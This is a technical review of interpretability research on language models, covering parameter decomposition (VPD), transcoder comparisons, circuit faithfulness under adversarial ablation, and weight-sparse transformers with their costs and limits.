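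The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the importance term closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. VPD treats the remainder of the original matrix as an extra piece with an importance of zero, so the subcomponents and the remainder add up to that matrix exactly.

The frequency term discourages subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. Suppose one subcomponent is fully important on 500 tokens in a batch, and we can split it into two that are each fully important on 250 of those tokens. The split leaves the importance term unchanged but lowers the frequency term from 500 × log₂(501), or about 4,480, to 2 × 250 × log₂(251), or about 3,990.

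Predicting causal importance takes a large auxiliary network, a transformer with eight layers and a width of 2,048. That works out to about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Its input includes activations from every layer and from both earlier and later tokens. VPD therefore identifies which subcomponents are necessary on a given token, but it doesn't give a simple rule for when they are necessary.

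Such a powerful network could also reconstruct the output well by encoding the right answer in its choice of masks. The researchers note that training directly on masks equal to g would make near-perfect reconstruction trivial. Random and adversarial masks make it harder to encode the answer this way, because the auxiliary network controls only the lower limit of each mask.

### How much of the model 205 subcomponents explain

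The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were live, meaning that their average causal importance exceeded one millionth. The model used an average of 205 live subcomponents (2.1%) per token, or between eight and nine per matrix.

Describing the 24 matrices exactly by singular value decomposition would take up to 24 × 768 = 18,432 pieces, nearly twice the number of live subcomponents. If the matrices have close to full rank, a large share of their directions must lie in the dead subcomponents and the remainder, which should be removable on every input. How well the rest reproduces the model depends on the masks:

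| Subcomponents kept, without the remainder | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, with g as the mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives recovered compute, the share of the original model's training compute that it took to reach the same loss. A loss of 2.94 corresponds to 11.8% because the original model reached that loss after 11.8% of its training compute. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so small differences in loss near the end produce large differences in recovered compute. The first 27% of the compute brought the loss down to 2.84, and the remaining 73% lowered it by only another 0.13. Recovered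 compute therefore drops from 82% to 27% when the loss rises by just 0.12.

Measured by loss, the damage is milder but still substantial. Keeping only the subcomponents whose importance is above zero raises the loss by 0.23, so the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about a fifth. The test of the local interaction basis on GPT-2 allowed a rise of 0.1 from a single block, whereas this test thins all 24 matrices together. Replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features gave a loss equivalent to training with 10% of the pretraining compute. This comparison is only rough, because the two models may differ in how efficiently they used their training compute.

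If the unimportant subcomponents had no effect, every row with masks would have nearly the same loss as the row with all subcomponents. The gap between 2.72 and 2.94 therefore measures how much the supposedly unimportant subcomponents still contribute together. Random masks give a lower loss than keeping only the important subcomponents, probably because they leave the unimportant ones at half strength on average.

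The adversary produces much larger effects. In a test on 128 texts, each subcomponent's r had to be the same in every text, so the adversary could not exploit the peculiarities of a single one.

| Adversarial steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

A model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8 from the original. After 160 steps, the masked model's divergence is far higher, although the adversary has fully removed only subcomponents that VPD classifies as unimportant.

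Complete robustness may be unreasonable to require. Suppose half of 9,000 unused subcomponents each add 0.01 to some quantity and the other half each subtract 0.01, so their total is zero. An adversary that removes all the ones that subtract leaves a total of 45, even though none of the subcomponents matters in normal use. The researchers accept this argument but still expect that a better decomposition could be much more robust. Until one is found, the 205 subcomponents are best seen as an approximate account of what the model uses on a token. The study also has no random control, so it is unclear how much of this sparsity comes from training.

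### The comparison with transcoders

At first sight, VPD describes the MLPs more efficiently than transcoders do. When the researchers replaced all four MLPs at once, VPD raised the loss less than both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders at equal sparsity. This held whether they measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP output or active parameters.

But VPD had been trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to reproduce the MLPs' activations. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer outperformed them. The best per-layer transcoders with 16 active features raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

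These transcoders worked well only under the conditions in which they had trained. Some had always received the original model's activations as input, while others had received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Swapping the conditions made both kinds fail:

| Method | Rise in loss, same condition as in training | Rise in loss, other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
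| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

A transcoder trained on flawed inputs can learn to correct the errors of earlier transcoders, which the original MLP does not do. VPD's stability is therefore better evidence that it describes the model's own computation than a slightly lower loss would be. Part of this stability is unsurprising, since VPD's training includes many partial replacements. It is unclear why replacing only the MLPs with VPD's version raises the loss more than masking all 24 matrices, which raised it by 0.23.

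VPD is much less prone to feature splitting than transcoders are. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, between 6,500 and 7,000 were live each time, by a slightly stricter count. The number of live transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

Although the number of subcomponents is stable, the subcomponents themselves vary between runs. The researchers trained VPD from five random starting points and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents and 1 for a perfect match. The directions of ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81, but matching a single direction is easier than matching a rank-one matrix, where both U and V have to match. VPD's U and V vectors scored 0.48 and 0.52 when compared separately. The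 researchers suspect that many equally good decompositions may exist. If so, a graph of interactions between subcomponents may also vary from run to run, as Li found for SAE features.

### Sparse use is not sparse interaction

Sparsely used subcomponents can still interact densely, just as sparsely active neurons can. All the subcomponents in use in an MLP's first matrix could act on the same neurons, so that each changes what the others contribute to the output. A description with few subcomponents would then still be complicated, because it would have to explain how they combine.

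The Jacobian SAE loss penalises interactions, but none of VPD's five loss terms does, so sparse interactions found with VPD would be more informative about the model.

VPD's training may still favour sparse interactions indirectly. The researchers speculate that many subcomponents can be removed only if few of them interact. If an unimportant subcomponent strongly affected neurons that an important one relied on, removing the unimportant one would change the output. This would limit interactions between used and unused subcomponents, but subcomponents used on the same token could still interact densely.

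*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* includes a preliminary measurement of interactions inside each MLP, between pairs of subcomponents of the matrix that feeds the neurons. These subcomponents can interact because the neurons are nonlinear. For example, a ReLU neuron outputs 2 if one subcomponent gives it an input of 2, and 0 if another gives it an input of −1. When both are present it outputs 1, but the separate outputs add up to 2. If two subcomponents never affect the same neuron on the same token, we can study their effects on the MLP's output separately.

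The interaction of subcomponent c with c′ is the product of two fractions:

I(c, c′) = [Σᵢ |Uᵢ꜀| |Uᵢ꜀′| / Σᵢ Uᵢ꜀²] × [Σₜ |g꜀a꜀| |g꜀′a꜀′| / Σₜ (g꜀a꜀)²]

The first fraction runs over neurons i and measures how much the two subcomponents connect to the same neurons. The second runs over tokens t and measures how often both subcomponents are important and have large activations a. Every subcomponent has an interaction of 1 with itself.

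For example, suppose c has a weight of 2 to neuron A alone, while c′ has weights of 1 to A and 2 to B. The first fraction is (2 × 1)/2² = 0.5. Suppose also that c is important on two tokens and c′ is important on one of those and two others, with an activation of 1 each time. The second fraction is then 1/2, so the interaction is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the other direction, the fractions are 2/5 and 1/3, so the interaction is about 0.13. The measure is asymmetric because one subcomponent can dominate a neuron that another affects only slightly.

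In the layer 0 MLP, most entries are much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones are for pairs in the same cluster, a group of subcomponents that an algorithm has found are often important together. Many others come from a few subcomponents that interact with nearly all the rest. The other MLPs show broadly the same pattern, but layer 1 has particularly many interactions, which the researchers take as a further sign that their decomposition of that layer is "somewhat pathological". Layer 1 also has only 848 live subcomponents, less than half as many as any other layer.

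Sparse use alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose two subcomponents are each important on 2% of tokens, independently of each other and with equal activations. The second fraction is then 0.02. If their weights to the neurons are random and follow the same normal distribution, the first fraction is about 2/π, or 0.64. Their interaction would be about 0.013, much smaller than 1, even though they connect to all the same neurons. A subcomponent that is important on almost every token would automatically appear to interact with nearly every other subcomponent. The algorithm also partly creates the clusters, because it groups subcomponents that are often important together, which also raises the second fraction.

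Small entries are therefore weak evidence that the subcomponents use different neurons. A better test would report the first fraction separately for pairs that are important on the same tokens, and compare it with the value after shuffling each subcomponent's weights among the neurons. The researchers call their measure "crude and imprecise" and say it does not show whether an interaction affects the model's output. They also argue on theoretical grounds that training should keep interactions between unrelated circuits in the same MLP weak, because strong interactions would make the circuits disturb each other.

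Attention provides more direct examples of sparse interaction. How strongly one token attends to another depends on the product of a query from the first and a key from the second. Splitting the query and key matrices into subcomponents turns this product into a sum with one term for each pair of query and key subcomponents. Layer 1 has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which make 720 pairs. One pair accounts for much of the attention to the most recent tokens, and removing its term destroys that attention in every head where the attention was at least moderately strong. Another query subcomponent, active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, interacts with two key subcomponents that respond to words such as "it" and "there".

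These pairs show that some behaviours depend on very few interactions, even when the computation is spread over several heads. However, the researchers chose these pairs as case studies, and all of them come from layer 1, whose decomposition the researchers trust least.

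## One prediction explained by six parts or by 150

The 205 subcomponents that VPD marks as important on an average token have to support the model's whole distribution over next tokens. Explaining why the model predicts one particular word should take fewer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests this on the sentence "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers found one explanation with six subcomponents and another with 150, depending on what they required of the ones they left out.

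### Two ways to prune

Both explanations start from the subcomponents with nonzero causal importance on this sentence. At 205 per token, the three tokens up to "lost" would have about 600. The researchers froze the subcomponents and adjusted only their importances g, separately at each token position, to make "her" likely with as few subcomponents as possible:

loss = −log p("her") + λ · (sum of gᵖ)

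The two methods compute p("her") with different masks. The lenient method multiplies each subcomponent by its g, so a subcomponent with g = 0 is removed. This only tests whether the remaining subcomponents are enough to predict "her". The strict method also requires "her" to stay likely under VPD's random and adversarial masks, which can leave dropped subcomponents partly or fully in place.

| Prediction | Pruning | Subcomponents | Original model | Masks equal to g | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
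|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her" | lenient | 6 | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her" | strict | 150 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his" (prince) | strict | 160 | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

Pruning with random masks but no adversary gave 14 subcomponents for "her", and the probability still fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

Leniently pruned graphs often give the right word a higher probability than the full model does, which the researchers take as a further sign of unfaithfulness. But the 150-part graph has the same problem, since removing the parts it leaves out raises the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 1.000. The loss falls whenever the probability of "her" rises, which encourages dropping subcomponents that make other words more likely. Both graphs are therefore better at explaining what makes "her" likely than why the model gives it a probability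 of only 0.586. The researchers' method also allows a loss for matching the model's full distribution at that position, which would better test whether a graph explains that probability.

### Two pathways to "her"

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that the subject is female. Two in the layer 0 MLP respond to "princess", a value subcomponent in layer 3 attention reads their output, and an attention output subcomponent writes the result to the residual stream at "lost". One of the MLP subcomponents responds to female names and text about women, but also to unrelated contexts. Removing only the attention output subcomponent from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his".

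The other two subcomponents are in the layer 2 MLP and make an object pronoun more likely after certain verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", the one that feeds the neurons is important on "do" and on the first "like", which is a verb, but not on the second "like".

The same two pathways are the strongest in the 150-part graph, so the lenient method finds something central. However, none of the six subcomponents belongs to a query or key matrix, and these matrices determine where each token attends. With both masked out completely, all attention scores should be equal, and "lost" would take an even average over the three tokens so far, which is enough to pick up "princess" in such a short sentence. In the 150-part graph, "lost" attends to "princess" through subcomponents that generally make each token attend to the previous one. The six-part version therefore seems to reach the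 right word partly in a different way from the model.

The pruning also removes whole subcomponents rather than single arrows. The arrows in these graphs are calculated from slopes, as in other attribution graphs. A graph of 150 subcomponents has 11,175 pairs, and the experiment does not show how many of them need to interact.

### Parts that cancel

A few parts can be enough to reproduce a score even when other parts affect it. Suppose three parts add +5, −5 and +1 to a word's score, for a total of 1. Removing the first two together leaves the score at 1, but removing only the +5 gives −4, and removing only the −5 gives 6. A lenient method would keep just the +1, because it never tests the score with only one of the other two present.

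Common circuit metrics would not reveal the problem. The +1 part is a perfect circuit by the metrics that Marks and colleagues introduced and Arora and colleagues also use. It reproduces the full score alone, so its faithfulness is 1, and ablating it leaves a score of 0, so its circuit completeness is 0.

Leaving out both the +5 and the −5 would be a reasonable simplification if they cancelled on every input. But if the −5 shrinks to −2 on another sentence, the true score is 4, while the one-part explanation still predicts 1. Combining explanations can also give a wrong score. If explaining a second prompt requires the +5 part but not the −5 part, a diagram that covers both prompts contains the +5 and the +1, and gives 6 on the original prompt instead of 1.

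The VPD researchers want robustness mainly because they hope to merge explanations of single predictions into an account of the whole model, which works only if parts needed for one prompt do no harm on another. They think the six subcomponents in the princess sentence promote "her" but do not suppress pathways that favour other words. The lenient test removes those pathways along with whatever suppresses them, whereas the adversary can restore the pathways without restoring what suppresses them.

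### From princess to prince

The researchers repeated the analysis on "The prince lost his crown", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Strict pruning kept 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 in the princess graph, 95 also appear here at the same token position, including the pathway from the verb to the pronoun. The subcomponents that carry the female attribute are missing, as expected.

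Lenient pruning again gave six subcomponents in two pathways, one from "prince" and one from "lost". None of these six is among the six for "princess". In the pathway from "lost", the verb in both prompts, lenient pruning kept two subcomponents in the layer 2 MLP for "princess" but two in the layer 0 MLP for "prince". The strict graph for "princess" has both pairs in this pathway, with the layer 0 pair feeding the layer 2 pair. Lenient pruning seems to have kept a different piece of the same longer chain each time, so comparing the small graphs would greatly understate how much the two computations share.

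When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six subcomponents from the prince graph, the model predicted "his". They suggest that male pronouns are the default unless something contradicts them. This test alone is weak evidence, because they had selected those six for producing "his". The full model also switches to "his" when they remove the attention output subcomponent for "princess", which is better evidence.

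### Closing a bracket

The third case is the text "< u , v >", where the model has to remember an open angle bracket. After "v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Strict pruning kept 158 subcomponents and lenient pruning kept 14. The 14-subcomponent graph again failed completely under adversarial masks.

This case also helps to rule out the difference in the penalty λ as the main explanation for the gap in size. For the princess sentence, the researchers set λ to 1.0 in the lenient method and 0.09 in the strict one, so the penalty for keeping parts was about eleven times as high for the smaller graph. For the bracket, the penalties were 0.1 and 0.05. With a penalty of 0.1, the strict method still kept 162 subcomponents for a closing bracket after "u", which the model also considers possible, so most of the difference between 14 and about 160 must come from the masks.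 It is unclear how much the penalty contributed to the difference between six and 150.

In the strict graph, layer 1 attention carries information about the open bracket to "v". Partly in response to this information, layer 2 attention attends to an earlier opening symbol and retrieves its type. The researchers checked both steps by removing the graph's attention output subcomponents at "v" from the full model. Removing the layer 1 subcomponents reduced the probability of the closing angle bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the layer 2 subcomponents reduced it to 0.02 and shifted the model towards other closing symbols, for example raising the probability of a round bracket from 0.079 to 0.279.

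The layer 1 result is the best evidence against the lenient test. When the researchers removed the same subcomponents from the 158-part graph, with everything outside it absent, the probability stayed at about 1.000, as if layer 1 attention were irrelevant. Under adversarial masks it fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 from ablating the full model without adversarial masks.

### Other circuits under stricter tests

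The VPD researchers conclude that the same weakness probably affects a large share of published work on finding circuits. The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says their result "casts some doubt on the faithfulness" of subnetworks from most other methods, because those methods use random or resampled replacements, or just remove as many nodes as possible without changing the output. The researchers did not test anyone else's circuits, so they are inferring this from a few predictions by one small model. Still, the usual tests do replace everything outside the circuit at once, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes its own resample-ablation results as an upper bound on how well a circuit performs alone.

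Some earlier work did look for worst cases. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested three published circuits by replacing everything outside each circuit with its values on another input. They tried a million pairs of inputs per circuit and measured the KL divergence from the full model's predictions:

| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
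| Naming the person who receives an object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Naming the next parameter in a description of a Python function | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completing a year with a later one | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The year circuit held up best. Even in its ten worst cases, its top answer matched the model's. The circuit for naming a recipient did worst on sentences about romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace, perhaps because other parts of the model become active on those sentences. The averages are high partly because this test was harder than the original. The paired sentences in the original test differed only in their names, but here the object and place could differ too.

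Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further with software that can prove a circuit is robust in small image classifiers. It certifies that the circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every set of values that inputs in a chosen range can produce in the components outside the circuit. Only 33–63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed, depending on the dataset and method. Circuits built to pass were at most about 5% larger on average, and on handwritten digits they were smaller.

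So robustness does not always require 25 times as many parts, probably in part because these tests are less strict than VPD's. The outside values all come from one real input, so contributions that cancel on every input still cancel during the test, whereas VPD's adversary can weaken each part separately. The networks are also much smaller and the range of inputs is limited. Even so, certification took about an hour and a half per circuit on one dataset, while the ordinary methods took a fraction of a second.

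Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if adding parts to a circuit that passes can never make it fail. The test in the cancellation example is not monotonic, because the +1 passes alone, fails once the +5 joins it, and passes again with all three parts. Under certain conditions, their certified tests are monotonic, as they must be for explanations to be merged safely.

Removing parts one at a time would reveal the cancelling pair, but it can miss parts that have backups. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads help output the name of the person receiving an object, and other heads take over if those are ablated. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 0.14 for the primary heads and 0.74 for the backups, which makes the backups look more important. When they prevented later heads from compensating, the effect was 1.16 for the primary heads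 and 0.60 for the backups.

They also found that methods trained for sufficiency can overshoot the original model's performance, as the princess graphs do. They scored circuits on twelve combinations of model and task, penalising any departure from that performance, with a maximum total of 12. Circuits from a method trained for sufficiency scored 1.0 in total, compared with 9.1 for circuits trained so that removing them destroys the behaviour.

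### How much robustness to require

Full robustness may also be too strict a requirement for a single prediction, because an adversary can exploit tiny contributions that normally cancel. Using the same masks on many texts would limit the adversary, but the VPD researchers cannot do this when they prune for one sentence. Instead, they let the adversary control only the subcomponents that were important on that sentence before pruning, and set the others at random.

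Some of the 150 subcomponents may remain in the graph only because the adversary could exploit their noise. The graph also seems to lack parts that matter, since the probability of "her" drops from 0.586 to 0.443 after four adversarial steps. The number 150 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on how many subcomponents the model uses for this prediction.

The researchers suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals people would realistically make, on the inputs they care about. For example, someone who deletes a model's knowledge of biology wants its behaviour on other subjects to stay the same, but a rare combination of masks that fails on one sentence would matter little. The lenient test falls short even of this standard in the bracket case, because it gave the wrong answer for an ordinary experiment, removing a group of attention subcomponents.

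### What a small core can predict

A small graph can still be useful for choosing interventions. The subcomponent whose removal turns "her" into "his" is one of the six. In the bracket case, the 14-part graph includes two MLP subcomponents that strongly affect the full model's prediction. Removing one lowers the probability from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The six-part graph also gives "her" a probability of 0.895 in another sentence, "The lady lost her crown", although this falls to 0.275 under random masks.

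It is less clear how far such cores generalize. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models. In circuits of MLP neurons, the neurons that recurred in at least half the examples typically made up only about 4% of each circuit. Ablating these shared neurons still damaged a task far more than ablating another task's shared neurons. Circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs were much more consistent, with about 80–90% of each circuit recurring, but they were hardly task-specific. With one of the two ranking methods, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

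Editing single subcomponents has had some success. The VPD researchers got the model to complete emoticons as surprised faces by changing what one subcomponent writes to the residual stream. However, ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they cherry-picked the task. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, results improved when the author fine-tuned just one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German.

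## Language models trained with most of their weights set to zero

The experiments so far looked for sparse interactions in networks whose training did not encourage them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and four colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small language models in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. If we treat the neurons and the entries of the residual stream as the features, these models have sparse interactions by construction. Gao writes in a later post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that they also have no interference weights, but that training them comes at "a terrible cost".

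### Training with few connections

The models resemble GPT-2, and most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries, or channels. They were trained on Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually keeps fewer over the first half of training. Zeroed weights still receive updates, so a weight can become nonzero again if it grows large enough.

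Token embeddings and biases are sparse too, and the model keeps only the largest quarter of the activations wherever a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. The one dense part is a table of about 4.2 million entries that adjusts the score of every possible next token based on the current token alone. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

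### A circuit with nine edges

Python strings must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened them. The model's circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges, each edge being one nonzero weight:

| From | To | Edges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 207 | neuron 863, layer 0 | 1 | detects an opening double quote |
| Channel 205 | neuron 2790, layer 0 | 1 | detects an opening single quote |
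| Both neurons | channel 985 | 2 | positive for either kind of quote |
| Both neurons | channel 460 | 2 | positive for double, negative for single |
| Channel 985 | key of head 82, layer 10 | 1 | marks the token to attend to |
| Channel 460 | value of head 82 | 1 | supplies the information to copy |
| Value of head 82 | channel 83 | 1 | writes the kind of quote at the last token |

The query at the last token is nearly constant, so the head attends to the earlier token with a large key, which is the opening quote. The head copies that token's positive or negative value to channel 83, which raises the score of the matching closing quote. The count of nine excludes the weights that compute channels 205 and 207 from the tokens and those that compute the scores from channel 83.

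The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 connections to the rest of the model, 32 of which play no part in this task. Gao and colleagues think this is few enough that someone could find the circuit without examples of the task. They are less hopeful about the circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and the components they left out of their description have another 1,217.

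The researchers could use the bracket circuit to predict mistakes. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all earlier tokens, and a later head leads the model to output two closing brackets if the average is high enough. A long list should lower the average, and the complete model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. An extra opening bracket in an earlier comment had the opposite effect, and the model output two closing brackets where one was needed. Long lists also misled dense models of similar capability, which suggests that these models use a similar average.

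### How much smaller the circuits are

To compare models, Gao and colleagues extracted circuits for 20 simple Python tasks. They learned masks that keep or remove each node and fixed the removed nodes at their mean activations. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a block reads or writes one residual channel. The masks were trained to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept, usually with a target loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of 86% for the right token. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights between its remaining nodes.

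By this measure, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit's nodes from the otherwise intact sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

Counting edges this way favours sparse models, because the pruning removes only nodes. If 20 channels feed 50 neurons in a dense model, the circuit has 1,000 edges, even if most are too weak to matter. A sparse model's circuit with the same 70 nodes would have far fewer edges. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this difference in image classifiers pruned after training. With 70% and 90% of the weights removed, circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the dense model's circuits at the same fidelity, but slightly more nodes.

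Training with sparse weights seems to do more than pruning afterwards. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on short stories, counting nodes instead of edges. (Drori is jacobcd52, who built the sparsely connected transcoders.) Sparse models needed fewer nodes than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, only some sparse models needed fewer, and the difference was smaller. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from counting edges, but nobody has reported how large the 16-fold gap would be if the dense model's weak edges were pruned too.

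### Circuits that pruning invents

Drori also showed that the pruning method can find circuits the model does not use. In one test, the pruned model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a pattern that makes no sense in English. It reached more than 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing correctly between "he" and "she".

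Another circuit chose the right pronoun without any query or key nodes. Its attention head attended evenly to all tokens, which worked because its value nodes responded almost only to names. In the original model, however, the same head attends strongly to the name. The six-part explanation of "her" in the princess sentence left out attention in the same way.

The clearest failure was on sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can solve these by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, but this fails when both names have the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender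 sentences.

These experiments set removed nodes to zero, because that usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori suspects that using averages would have made the circuits more faithful but added about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass resample ablation, a stricter test. The 16-fold figure is therefore a comparison of the smallest circuits that can do a task, which may be smaller than those the models use. Drori concludes that the pruning is flawed, which leaves open whether sparse training itself makes a model's computation simpler.

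### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, in both training and use, partly because of hardware. The fast units of an H100 graphics processor multiply dense blocks of numbers at about 989 trillion operations per second, while the units that can handle scattered nonzero weights perform about 60 trillion. Training also computes gradients for all the weights, including those set to zero. Gao and colleagues expect that these models will never be as efficient as dense ones and consider it infeasible to train leading models this way.

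In the scaling experiments, models had between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights. With the total number of weights held constant, reducing the number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, since each neuron then has fewer connections and training can put them in more places. More training data lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

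Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits this simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this limit and the amount of compute these models require as open problems.

### Interpreting single weights

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the weight may do other things in other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model was built for. They tested MLP weights in four models: the Python model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on the same stories with the same architecture, and Pythia-70M.

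For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read these passages and wrote 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, for example "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule holds, and then only where it holds:

recovery = 1 − (rise in loss with the weight kept only where the rule holds) / (rise with the weight removed everywhere)

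inverse = the same, with the weight kept only where the rule does not hold

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only where the rule holds leaves a rise of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where the rule doesn't hold leaves a rise of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule may hold at no more than half of all positions, so a random rule would score at most about 0.5.

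| Model | Pass on the text used to write the rule | Pass on new text | Pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python model, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Story model, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two story models give the cleanest comparison, because the others differ in training text and architecture. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models always ranked in the same order.

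Part of the gap between the sparse and dense models arises because most single weights in a dense model have little effect, which makes their scores noisy. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect passed the strictest test. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size, the sparse models still had more interpretable weights, so noise is probably not the whole explanation.

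One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Separate weights matter for numbers with one, two and three digits, so examining the weights individually reveals a distinction that the description "detects numbers" leaves out.

Even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have a role that the rules cannot express. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when they could also refer to the previous eight. The rules also predict when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count the zero weights as trivially interpretable, and on that basis say that the great majority of parameters in these models have an explanation. For a model with 99% zeros, that would be true even if nobody could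 explain any of the nonzero weights.

### Linking sparse models to existing ones

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP block. The training penalizes translation errors. It also runs text through the first part of one model and the rest of the other, and penalizes differences between the resulting predictions and the dense model's.

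In one test, the researchers changed a single channel in the sparse model from its value for a double quote to its value for a single quote and translated that change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat a "return True" line as "while True", had a weaker effect. Both models had four layers, and the researchers chose the channels by hand. The edits suggest that the dense model contains the same information in a usable form, but they do not test whether it computes that information through equally few connections.

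In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from the dense model's weights and approximated each matrix W as a product AB of two sparse matrices. For GPT-2 small's 48 attention and MLP matrices, the sparse matrices had 26.8 million nonzero entries in total, about a third of the original count. The resulting model had a loss of 3.90, which fell to 3.44 after they retrained the nonzero values. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 and needed about 140 times as much text.

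This takes much less compute, but it is weak evidence of sparse wiring in GPT-2. A third is much more than one in 1,000, and the model was retrained to predict text rather than to match GPT-2, so the retraining may have changed the computation. Yan and colleagues also found that the units feeding the MLP neurons interact broadly through the nonlinearity.

Attention between tokens is easier to make sparse. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added gates that can stop one token from attending to another, and penalised open gates while keeping the loss near a target. OLMo-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, kept 0.44% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The circuits for some tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges than in the original model. The method leaves the weights dense, so it limits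 which tokens exchange information but not how many features interact when they do.

### Two readings of the larger dense circuits

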